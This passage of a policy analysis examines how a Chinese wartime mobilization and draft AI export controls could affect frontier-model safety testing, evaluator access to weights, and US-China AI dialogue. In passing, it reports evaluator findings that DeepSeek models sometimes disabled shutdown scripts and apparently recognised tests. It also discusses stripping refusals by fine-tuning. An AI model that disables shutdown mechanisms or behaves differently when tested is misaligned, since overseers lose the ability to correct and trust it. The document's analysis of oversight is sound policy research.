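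These controls could also affect what a developer publishes about its own models. In wartime, officials might treat a model card as a leak if it described how well a new system could break into power networks, even if the same disclosure would seem useful in peacetime. This is also an inference, since the draft does not mention model cards. Article 11 of the adopted law explicitly requires anyone who learns state secrets, work secrets or trade secrets through mobilization work to keep them confidential. This protects a developer whose technology officials have inspected, but it could also prevent the developer's engineers from revealing a fault they had found in a military version of its model.

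### Testing and civilian regulation

The April draft does not suspend product testing or civilian regulation, and neither do the adopted law's general rules or its chapters on planning, reserves and military production. The official summary of the final changes mentions no such suspension. The pause on lawsuits shows that legislators could write one when they wanted to, but it covers legal disputes, not safety checks. The CAC's filing rules therefore continue to apply to public chatbots during mobilization unless officials change them by other means. They might try to use the catch-all for special measures, which is vague enough to permit the attempt.

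The law sets some rules on quality. Products in the defence catalogue must follow suitable civilian standards where these exist, and military standards where the civilian ones fall short. Under Article 49, military producers must guarantee the quality of their goods and deliver them on time. These rules do not require testing for catastrophic risks. If a developer could not finish its safety tests before a military deadline, the law would not settle whether the tests or the deadline should take priority.

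## Export controls on model weights

It is unclear whether the mobilization law lets officials seize unpublished weights. Separate rules are beginning to govern whether developers may send weights abroad. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including China's largest models, and told companies to start registering certain transfers immediately. The proposal affects safety testing because foreign evaluators can examine a Chinese model thoroughly only if they have its weights.

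### Announcement No. 48

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部 2026). Its two halves have different legal force.

The ministries have proposed, in draft, adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI group covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the controls apparently remained a proposal.

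The other half is a registration duty, which began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it exports a technology on the draft list in any of these ways:

- It transfers ownership abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
- It licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.
- A foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or actual controller.
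- The commerce ministry has expressly required registration for that kind of case.

The duty also covers exports that had started but not finished. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The ministries did not list safety test results among the main items to report, and the announcement does not require companies to wait for approval.

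The rule on foreign owners is probably partly a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the new controls, 荣 (2026) argues that the case did much to push the government towards formal rules.

### The three tests for a model

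According to 荣, a large model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank in the top ten worldwide.

玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists the same three measures.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. This exceeds the second threshold by 40%, which is enough by itself. K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis' tests in July, so it would meet the ranking test too if officials used that index and it were still in the top ten.

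But the controls don't cover K3, because Moonshot published its weights in July and the ministries exclude technology already in the public domain. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is exempt for the same reason. It has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 ranks it in the world's top ten. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

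The compute test is probably harder to meet than the parameter test. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) times the number of training tokens. Many very large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

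A model could stop meeting the ranking test simply because competitors had released better models, even though it would be just as useful to a hacker as before.

A model can also fall under the export controls because of its training data, regardless of its size. The draft restricts the export of models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service, and prohibits the export of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category in Chinese law. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) translates "core data" as "national key sensitive data".

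### Prohibited, restricted and exempt exports

The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology, though for some kinds of export the licence would be automatic.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
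| Weights the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson's criterion was whether restricted technology moves out of China. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's machines and only the model's answers are sent abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the exemption for API access could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer a prohibited one to foreigners online.

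The automatic licence for future open releases is more surprising. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), also highlights it. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model at one foreign bank, but it could publish the same weights worldwide almost as soon as it filed the form for an automatic licence.

荣 lists separate tests for agents, and meeting any one of them is enough for restriction. For example, an agent qualifies if it can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and a 90% success rate on the steps, or if it can choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. The draft prohibits the export of high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. A developer that adapted a restricted agent for the PLA might therefore be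 unable to export that version.

### Offensive cyber tools

The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. They would only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, presumably because defenders need it too. The spokesperson said attackers could use the prohibited technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, or to get past a country's security defences.

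This division can work for specialised tools but is hard to apply to general models, which can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and help fix it. If officials treated a general model that is very good at writing attack code as a malicious-code technology, its developer could not legally publish the weights. The developer would automatically get a licence to publish them if officials treated it as an ordinary large model. This choice may matter more for catastrophic misuse than any of the numerical thresholds, and the ministry does not resolve it in its public explanation.

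Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities. The model's weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and the final controls would exclude them if the ministries keep the current exemption.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, then published models openly and licensed them abroad. This took at most six days. It did not name the models, but one may have been V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 17 October, the day after the duty began.

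The report suggests that officials count an open release as licensing technology for use abroad, although the announcement does not list open releases among its cases. The form is awkward to use for an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination to enter on it.

The account wanted to calm fears that China was ending AI exports, so it had a reason to publicise quick successes. Foreigners were also using DeepSeek's models long before the registration, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* points out. Two smooth registrations are decent evidence that the government did not intend to stop open releases in October 2026, but they are no evidence that anyone checked the models for dangerous capabilities.

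### Catastrophic misuse or the protection of technology

The ministry's stated aims do include preventing catastrophic misuse. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious groups might endanger national security and humanity's common security if they obtained the cyber technologies. The spokesperson also wanted to keep AI under human control, and used nearly the same phrase as Xi and TC260.

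Most of the tests serve other purposes. Compute, parameters and rank measure how advanced a model is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. The rules on core and important data protect national secrets. The draft also covers chip designs and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, which seem to be of little use to a terrorist. Global Times quotes Chinese experts who want to prevent the "outflow of core technologies", and 荣 describes a new phase in which technological sovereignty comes first.

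The ministries address biological risk in the biomedicine section of the draft, which would prohibit exports of technology involving pathogens. None of the AI items that the ministry, 荣 or 玉渊谭天 described covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons. A model that was excellent at helping make both could still be exported freely if it was small, fell outside the top ten and was trained on ordinary data.

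Export controls also do not address misuse inside China, and because online services are exempt, foreign users can still put harmful questions to a restricted model. The exemption is defensible on safety grounds because a developer can monitor its own service, refuse requests and close accounts. The automatic licence for open weights is much harder to defend on those grounds.

But protecting Chinese technology also seems unlikely to have been the licence's only aim, because publishing weights gives that technology to American competitors too. Officials more likely wanted to keep the business and influence that open models bring. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The evidence so far suggests that preventing catastrophic misuse is a real aim for cyber tools but a minor one for the models themselves.

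### Which outside tests depend on open weights

玉渊谭天 makes a good case that open weights help safety. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, but testing it takes far fewer. Researchers and governments elsewhere can use the weights to reproduce a safety problem and build tools to deal with it. The same argument implies that outsiders would lose a lot if China stopped publishing weights.

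If export controls cut off access to the weights, foreign testers could still run some evaluations through an API, as Concordia AI did when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five risk areas. The following comparison assumes that foreigners can still use the online service and that the developer gives testers no special access.

| Test | With the weights | Online only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | Yes | Partly, because safeguards may block answers |
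| Attempts to get round safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Guardrails around the developer's service | No | Yes |
| Behaviour as an agent, including shutdown | Yes | Mostly |
| Capability after someone trains away the refusals | Yes | No |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Yes | No |
| Exact repetition of a test months later | Yes | Only if the developer keeps that version |

Testers would lose the ability to train the model further, which matters because a model's refusals can hide its abilities. A tester who asks an online model for help with a pathogen and is refused learns little about what the model knows. With the weights, the tester can use further training to remove the refusals and ask again. Closing the weights would also make it much harder for the public to remove the refusals, so there would be less need to know what the model can do without them. But the PLA, or anyone who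 stole the model, could still alter it.

Studying a model's internal workings could help with models that recognise tests, as DeepSeek's apparently did. Researchers might find signs that the model treats a test differently from real work, which someone testing it online would have to guess from what it writes.

Online tests also depend on the developer's goodwill, because the developer can read the questions, block an account or quietly replace the model. A government would be reluctant to send classified questions about weapons to a server in China, even in peacetime. If it has downloaded the weights, it can ask those questions on its own isolated machines without telling anyone.

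### If the state closed the weights in a war

The announcement does not mention war. But once the catalogue is in force, officials could probably stop open releases without a new law by withdrawing the automatic licence or moving large models to the prohibited list. The ministry already plans to adjust the catalogue as technology develops.

Officials have considered something similar in peacetime. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, led by the commerce ministry from June 2026, on options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne reports that the talks also covered unreleased models. The October draft is much closer to light registration.

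A war over Taiwan would give Chinese officials stronger reasons to restrict exports of model weights. The PLA builds systems on published Chinese models, so an enemy with the same weights could search them for weaknesses. Officials might also want to deny foreign armed forces a free and capable model. But restrictions would end the well-established practice of publishing weights, which Stanford HAI traces to the rush to build language models after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

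If the state restricted access only to the weights, foreigners could still run the online tests in the table, at least until China or their own government cut the connection. With a developer's permission, evaluators in China, such as Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, might keep better access, because giving them the weights would not be an export.

Foreigners could still study copies they had already downloaded, but these would become a poor guide to newer models fairly quickly, as GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability over GLM-5.2 suggests. If foreigners also lost online access, they could not test the newer models. Their governments would have to rely on intelligence and on what Chinese officials chose to tell them, perhaps through the channel for reporting AI incidents that China and the United States set up in September 2026.

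## How mobilization could change testing and the weight given to catastrophic risk

No Chinese rule provides for fewer safety tests in wartime. If a war over Taiwan changed testing, the causes would probably be shortages, deadlines and secrecy, and some kinds of test would be affected much more than others. These are inferences, since no such war has happened.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Military use | Catastrophic risk | Who could waive it |
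|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic safety commitments | No | Not mentioned | Only in vague terms | Each company |
| Seoul commitments (Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI) | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Each company |
| Developers' own safety testing | No | Only if the developer adapts the model itself | Sometimes, mostly hacking | The developer |
| Filing with the CAC | Yes, for public services | Outside its scope | Hardly at all | The CAC and six other agencies, by amending the rules |
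| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | No duties for the armed forces | Yes | Nobody needs to |
| PLA purchase contracts | Yes, for the supplier | Yes | No known requirement | The military buyer |
| National Defense Mobilization Law | Yes | Yes | No | The legislature's Standing Committee |
| Export controls on AI | Registration does, but the controls are a draft | Would ban exports of some defence agents | Partly, for cyber tools | The commerce and science ministries |

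The legally binding rules contain little about catastrophic risk, and the documents that address it directly are voluntary. The export controls come closest to being both binding and concerned with catastrophic risk, but they govern what leaves the country and do not require anyone to test a model.

No rule requires a developer to test for biological misuse or loss of control before a release, so a government that wanted a model quickly would have almost nothing to waive.

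It is also unclear who in the Chinese government would insist on such tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The people who know how to test them lack political power, which is held by ministries without the technical skill. The paper describes much the same gap in Washington. Its subject is diplomacy, but the gap would also matter in a war, when a developer with an alarming test result would need an official willing to delay a military project.

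### Staff and computing power

The mobilization law gives officials fairly clear powers to call up engineers and take servers, and a chip shortage would give them a reason to use those powers. Chinese labs already complain that they have too little computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time covering data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would probably cut off much of the remaining foreign supply.

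#### An imaginary developer with 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips and uses 500 of them for safety testing, and the state then takes 4,000 of the 10,000. If the company cuts every use by the same proportion, 300 chips remain for testing. If it reserves 5,900 for training and paying customers, 100 remain for testing.

Suppose also that a full set of tests on a new model takes the original 500 chips two weeks, or 7,000 chip-days.

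| | Before | Proportional cut | Training and services protected | Testing protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and services | 9,500 | 5,700 | 5,900 | 5,500 |
| Safety testing | 500 | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Time for a full set of tests | 14 days | 23 days | 70 days | 14 days |

With 100 chips, the company would need ten weeks to run tests that used to take two. If its military customer wanted the model in two weeks, the company could finish only a fifth of the tests.

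But the last column shows that a developer could protect testing with only a small cut to its other work. Keeping all 500 chips for testing would leave training and services with 5,500, which is 200 (about 3.5%) fewer than under a proportional cut. So if testing collapsed after the requisition, that would be partly the developer's choice.

A company with 40% fewer training chips would presumably finish new models more slowly, so it would have fewer of them to test. If its computing power for testing were cut by the same proportion, the amount available for each new model might hardly change. Testing is more likely to fall short if the army wants many adapted versions of one model, because each version takes little computing power to make but needs its own tests.

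#### Evidence that the state might leave the developers alone

A government that wanted better military models might give the leading developers more chips. Taking chips from DeepSeek would slow down the company whose models PLA buyers request most often, so the government could more easily take them from data centres used to recommend videos or clothes. State-backed investors have recently invested in DeepSeek, which fits this view, but they did so in peacetime and partly for commercial reasons.

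The state may also be slow to find what it needs. In a discussion of drones quoted by Domino Theory, a Beijing defence think tank argued that civilian resources do not become real defence capability until the authorities can identify, organise and legally allocate them. Chips are easier to count than drones, but an army may have little immediate use for a cluster that one company has set up for its own software.

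A shortage of staff could limit testing more than a shortage of chips. A company can rent a server or run a test overnight, but it cannot quickly replace someone who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. Such people would probably be in demand for biological defence and military medicine.

Called-up engineers might also test the military version of their own model. The country might then do as much testing as before, but on different systems and for a different customer. Mobilization could plausibly divert staff and computing power, but the evidence that safety testing would lose the most is indirect. The evidence is mainly that Chinese labs seem to give catastrophic risk low priority in peacetime.

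### Military versions outside the filing system

Developers don't have to file military models with regulators even in peacetime, so a war would change the number of these models more than their legal status. The PLA would probably want more of them and would be unlikely to extend its already short deadlines.

A war could also improve one part of the process if officials ordered developers to adapt their own models, because less of the work would fall to contractors who had only downloaded the weights. However, the developers might not have time to repeat their tests.

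The United States and China have discussed limits on military AI, but not on how armies test it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

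Even a firm agreement of this kind would not cover testing. A commander could comply by personally approving every strike, even if the advice came from a model that nobody had tested properly.

### The CanSino vaccine

China's armed forces have at least once cleared a new technology for their own use before its final tests. In 2020 CanSino Biologics developed a Covid-19 vaccine, Ad5-nCoV, with the Beijing Institute of Biotechnology, which is part of the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. On 25 June the vaccine received a special military drug approval, valid for one year. *CanSino's recombinant COVID-19 vaccine approved as special military drug* (Leng and Ma, 2020) identifies the Health Bureau of the Central Military Commission's Logistics Support Department as the body that granted it.

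The civilian drug regulator was not involved in the military approval of CanSino's COVID-19 vaccine. According to Global Times' *COVID-19 vaccine receives special military drug approval in China*, only the military could use the vaccine, and CanSino needed the Health Bureau's permission to offer it more widely. China had repeatedly insisted that the pandemic had not affected its military (CNN, 2020), so the government had not acknowledged any outbreak among troops before the approval.

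#### The evidence in June 2020 and afterwards

By then, CanSino had completed only small trials in China, with 108 people in phase 1 and 508 in phase 2, according to the review article *COVID-19 vaccines*. Researchers unblinded the phase 2 trial, revealing who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo, just two weeks before the approval. CanSino said the trials had proved the vaccine safe and shown some efficacy, according to Reuters' *CanSino's COVID-19 vaccine candidate approved for military use in China* (2020).

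A total of 616 participants is too few to rule out rare harms. Even if all of them had received the vaccine, a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 would have had about a 54% chance of not appearing.

CanSino had not yet arranged its final-stage trial when the military approval came. GEN's *Candidate* reports that on 11 July a company founder was still describing contacts with officials in Russia, Brazil, Chile and Saudi Arabia about a 40,000-person trial. The trial began on 22 September, 89 days after the approval.

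The vaccine was safe and moderately effective. *Convidecia, a single-dose vaccine, is 91.7% effective against severe COVID-19*, a press release from The Lancet posted on Scimex, describes a trial that randomised 36,727 adults in five countries. Four weeks or more after one dose, 45 of 10,660 vaccinated people had developed symptomatic Covid-19, compared with 105 of 10,590 who got a placebo. The researchers calculated an efficacy of 57.5% against symptomatic disease and 91.7% against severe disease, and found no serious side effects that they attributed to the vaccine. Malaysiakini's *CanSinoBIO's vaccine 57.5% effective against Covid in Phase III trial* adds that protection appeared lower in older people, which matters less for an army because soldiers are generally younger than the public.

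The civilian regulator gave the vaccine conditional approval on 25 February 2021, as CanSino Biologics' *NMPA’s Grant of Conditional Marketing Authorization for Recombinant COVID-19 Vaccine* records. The military had approved it eight months earlier.

The precedent supports two points about AI. A separate military authority can clear a product for the armed forces months before civilian approval, and early use does not have to end testing, since CanSino ran the large trial afterward. The good result does not show that the June decision was sound, because nobody knew the result then.

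#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaccine developers follow agreed trial stages, so anyone can see that the PLA went ahead with a vaccine before phase 3. If the PLA deployed an AI model without testing it for loss of control, outsiders who learned of the deployment still could not point to a missing stage, because AI developers have no agreed final trial.

AI models and vaccines also differ in whom they can harm. An army has a strong reason to be careful with vaccines because a bad one mainly hurts the soldiers who receive it, whereas a model that helps design a cyberattack can do most of its damage to people who never used it.

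Doctors can stop giving a vaccine, but copies of an AI model are hard to withdraw. A military unit can also retrain a model the day after it is tested, whereas the vaccine CanSino tested in September was the same product the military had approved in June. PLA scientists helped develop that vaccine, while the models in PLA procurement records come from companies that may never have dealt with the army.

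The vaccine was more strictly controlled in one respect, because its approval came from a named office, applied to a limited group and expired after a year. No comparable military approval for AI models is publicly known. The comparison also favors the PLA, since a vaccine is meant to reduce a catastrophe, while an offensive cyber model could cause one.

### Foreign talks and outside scrutiny

In August 2022 China broke off military talks with the United States over an event much smaller than a war, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China's response, listed on 5 August in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), was to cancel talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under a maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation in other fields, including legal assistance and climate change.

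The ministry said it was "canceling" the three military dialogues and "suspending" the rest, but the military break was also temporary. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023, about fifteen months later, to resume high-level military contacts.

China halted the maritime meetings even though they were meant to prevent accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft. It also suspended the climate talks, which dealt with a shared global danger. China's defence ministry called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. Suspending talks that Washington values is a way to send such a warning, and China could suspend talks on catastrophic AI risk for the same reason.

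#### What a war could interrupt

China and the United States have built several AI channels since May 2026. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the leaders' summit in Washington that month, both sides said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

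Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting mentions communication on AI safety risks in general but no exchange of testing methods. A war might therefore end a technical exchange that had barely begun, so Chinese developers would lose little that they have today.

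The incident channel has a better chance of surviving. Both governments would have a stronger reason to keep it during a war, because either could mistake a malfunctioning AI agent for an enemy attack. But officials would use it to pass on warnings, not to share test results.

The AI dialogue belongs to the trade track, which gives it only limited protection. A freeze like the one in 2022 might stop military talks but not trade talks, while a war involving the United States would probably stop both.

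Unofficial contacts may be more durable. The United States Institute of Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies later studied the 2022 crisis together, and *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (United States Institute of Peace, 2025) draws on interviews with policymakers and analysts in both countries. Researchers from both countries could therefore still work together on one of their governments' worst recent quarrels, but they did so in peacetime. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American AI researchers already have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

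The talks can lapse without any crisis. Asia Society reports that the official AI channel opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the change of American administration. Xiao notes that the two governments then went more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

#### Evaluators on both sides

Foreign testers would lose much of their access to Chinese models if China stopped releasing model weights and blocked foreign use of its online services. The US government might also withhold what it knew about Chinese models, since it would have an obvious reason to keep that secret in a war. According to Asia Society, US officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its assessments. CAISI published findings on two Chinese models the following month, so the pause was either short or incomplete.

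Testing could continue in secret. US nuclear officials have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret setting since April 2024. It is unclear whether China has a comparable programme.

Mobilization could keep evaluators in Beijing from publishing faults they find in Chinese models. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both reported in 2026 that DeepSeek models sometimes disabled shutdown scripts. If the PLA were using a similar model in a war, publishing such a finding would reveal a weakness in a Chinese military system to an enemy. Officials might block publication, or the evaluators might decide against it. The developer could still learn of the fault privately and fix it, but the public would have no way of knowing whether it had.

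The loss of outside scrutiny is the best supported of the four effects. China has cut off safety-related talks before because of disputes over Taiwan, and access to the models depends on decisions that either government could reverse quickly. Losing outside scrutiny would also make the other effects harder to detect.

### Political content and military reliability

Some tests would probably become stricter, starting with the political checks on chatbots, which the CAC can tighten without changing any law. Developers would have to write new test questions about the blockade, the casualties and the behaviour of foreign governments, then retrain or filter their models until the answers matched the official line.

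This would have limits, because officials would want chatbots in hospitals, ministries and transport companies to remain useful, and the national standard already limits needless refusals. The CAC is busy with new filings even in peacetime, so in a crisis it might order companies to remove topics, which is faster than examining models again.

Stricter political tests would do little to reduce catastrophic risk and could slightly increase it, because the same employees often write the questions, judge the answers and adjust the training for both kinds of test. A team that spent a month testing whether its model repeats forbidden accounts of a naval battle would have less time to find out whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

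The effect on military reliability is harder to predict. PLA writers already complain about unstable tactical advice and test results they cannot reproduce. A war would expose such faults quickly, and commanders who had seen a drone attack the wrong target would want better tests. But they might also accept an unreliable system because the alternative was no system.

Stricter reliability tests would help with some forms of loss of control, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop, but not with misuse. Making a model more reliable can also conflict with preventing misuse. A commander would want a model that carries out every order from its user, but such a model would also obey a thief or a disloyal officer who got hold of a copy. A military version with its refusals removed could pass all its tests and be more dangerous than the original.

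### Why war might lower the weight given to catastrophic risk

Mobilization could lead Chinese officials to give catastrophic AI risk less attention, even if they still believed it was real. A catastrophe caused by AI is uncertain and may be years away, whereas a government losing a war faces a danger that is certain and close. CAICT's low ranking for loss of control in 2025 already reflected this reasoning.

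Voluntary tests could lapse without anyone deciding to lower standards, as engineers turned to other work. A developer can drop a test for biological risks without telling anyone, whereas abolishing the filing system would require a minister to sign an order.

Rivalry with the United States would add to the pressure. Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has since called the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese planner who took these remarks seriously would expect little American restraint in peacetime and even less in a war, and would think that delays for testing helped the enemy.

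Treating AI as a matter of national security can also narrow the range of risks tested. The American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified evaluation process that, according to Asia Society, concentrates on cyber capabilities. If Chinese officials did the same in a war, developers might test more thoroughly for hacking and neglect biological risks. The PLA would also find the results of the hacking tests useful.

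### Why a leadership intent on control might keep or raise it

In July 2026, Xi made safety one of the four main parts of his speech at the World AI Conference and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to Xiao. He raised human control of AI again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Chinese officials pay close attention to phrases he repeats, and a minister responsible for the first serious failure of control would be at risk.

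The Communist Party also has reasons to want AI systems that obey orders, apart from any concern for humanity in general. It insists on commanding the armed forces, and a system that ignores orders threatens that command, as a disobedient general would. War would make disobedience more dangerous. An agent that exceeded its permissions in peacetime might delete some files, while one connected to military networks might attack a target that Chinese leaders had deliberately left alone and bring another country into the war.

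Mobilization would also concentrate power. In peacetime, an official worried about a model has to persuade several ministries and a private company to hold it back. In a war, the top leadership could order the developer to do so and expect it to obey within hours. The leadership could also assign chips and engineers to testing, or forbid the army to connect an unreliable agent to its weapons.

Secrecy might reduce some of the danger, because criminals and terrorists could not download and alter weights that China no longer published. Officials would probably withhold the weights for military reasons, but the effect on misuse would be the same.

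### Which premises the evidence supports

The texts of the commitments, the filing rules and the mobilization law strongly support the claim that no binding rule protects the tests, without any guess about motives. The claim that nobody would insist on the tests is somewhat weaker, because the fragmented bureaucracy Asia Society described was a peacetime one, and during a mobilization a leader who cared enough about the tests could put someone in charge of them.

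The PLA's contract deadlines and the vaccine approval moderately support the idea that war rewards speed over testing. The vaccine's developers still ran a proper trial, but they had a civilian regulator and foreign customers to satisfy. An AI developer working on a military model would have neither.

CAICT's ranking is weaker evidence because it may be out of date, but it is still reasonable to assume that officials would see a war as more urgent than loss of control.

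Xi's statements that he wants AI to stay under control are good evidence only of his public position. He made them at conferences and summits, where they required little of China and compared favorably with Trump's position. There is no public case of Chinese leaders ordering a developer to hold back a capable model because of catastrophic risk, so it is hard to know how much military advantage Xi would give up for safety.

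A leadership intent on control would also not necessarily care about every catastrophic risk. Wanting control gives it a fairly strong reason to worry about military agents that might disobey, but only a weak reason to worry about biological misuse, because a model that helps a criminal make a pathogen may be perfectly obedient. It gives the leadership almost no reason to worry about cyberattacks that the state itself has ordered.

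Mobilization does concentrate power, but this could either reduce or increase the risk, because leaders who can stop a model within hours can also demand one within hours. Their concern about catastrophic risk would reduce it only if it were passed on to the people running the tests, and if those people had time, chips and permission to report bad news. This would require an institution that turns a leader's general instruction into a test whose result can stop a deployment. It is not clear that China has built one in peacetime, and building one during a war would be difficult.

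Mobilization seems more likely to weaken testing for biological and chemical misuse than testing of military systems' obedience, because the misuse tests could disappear through neglect. Standards for obedience seem at least as likely to hold or rise as to fall, since a failure would hurt both the army and the party leadership.

The length of the war would also matter. A conflict of three or four weeks might end before any leading developer finished a new model, so the models in use would be ones that had been tested, well or badly, in peacetime. A blockade or mobilization lasting a year or two would cover several generations of models. Developers would have to decide repeatedly how much to test, with fewer chips and few outsiders able to check their work.
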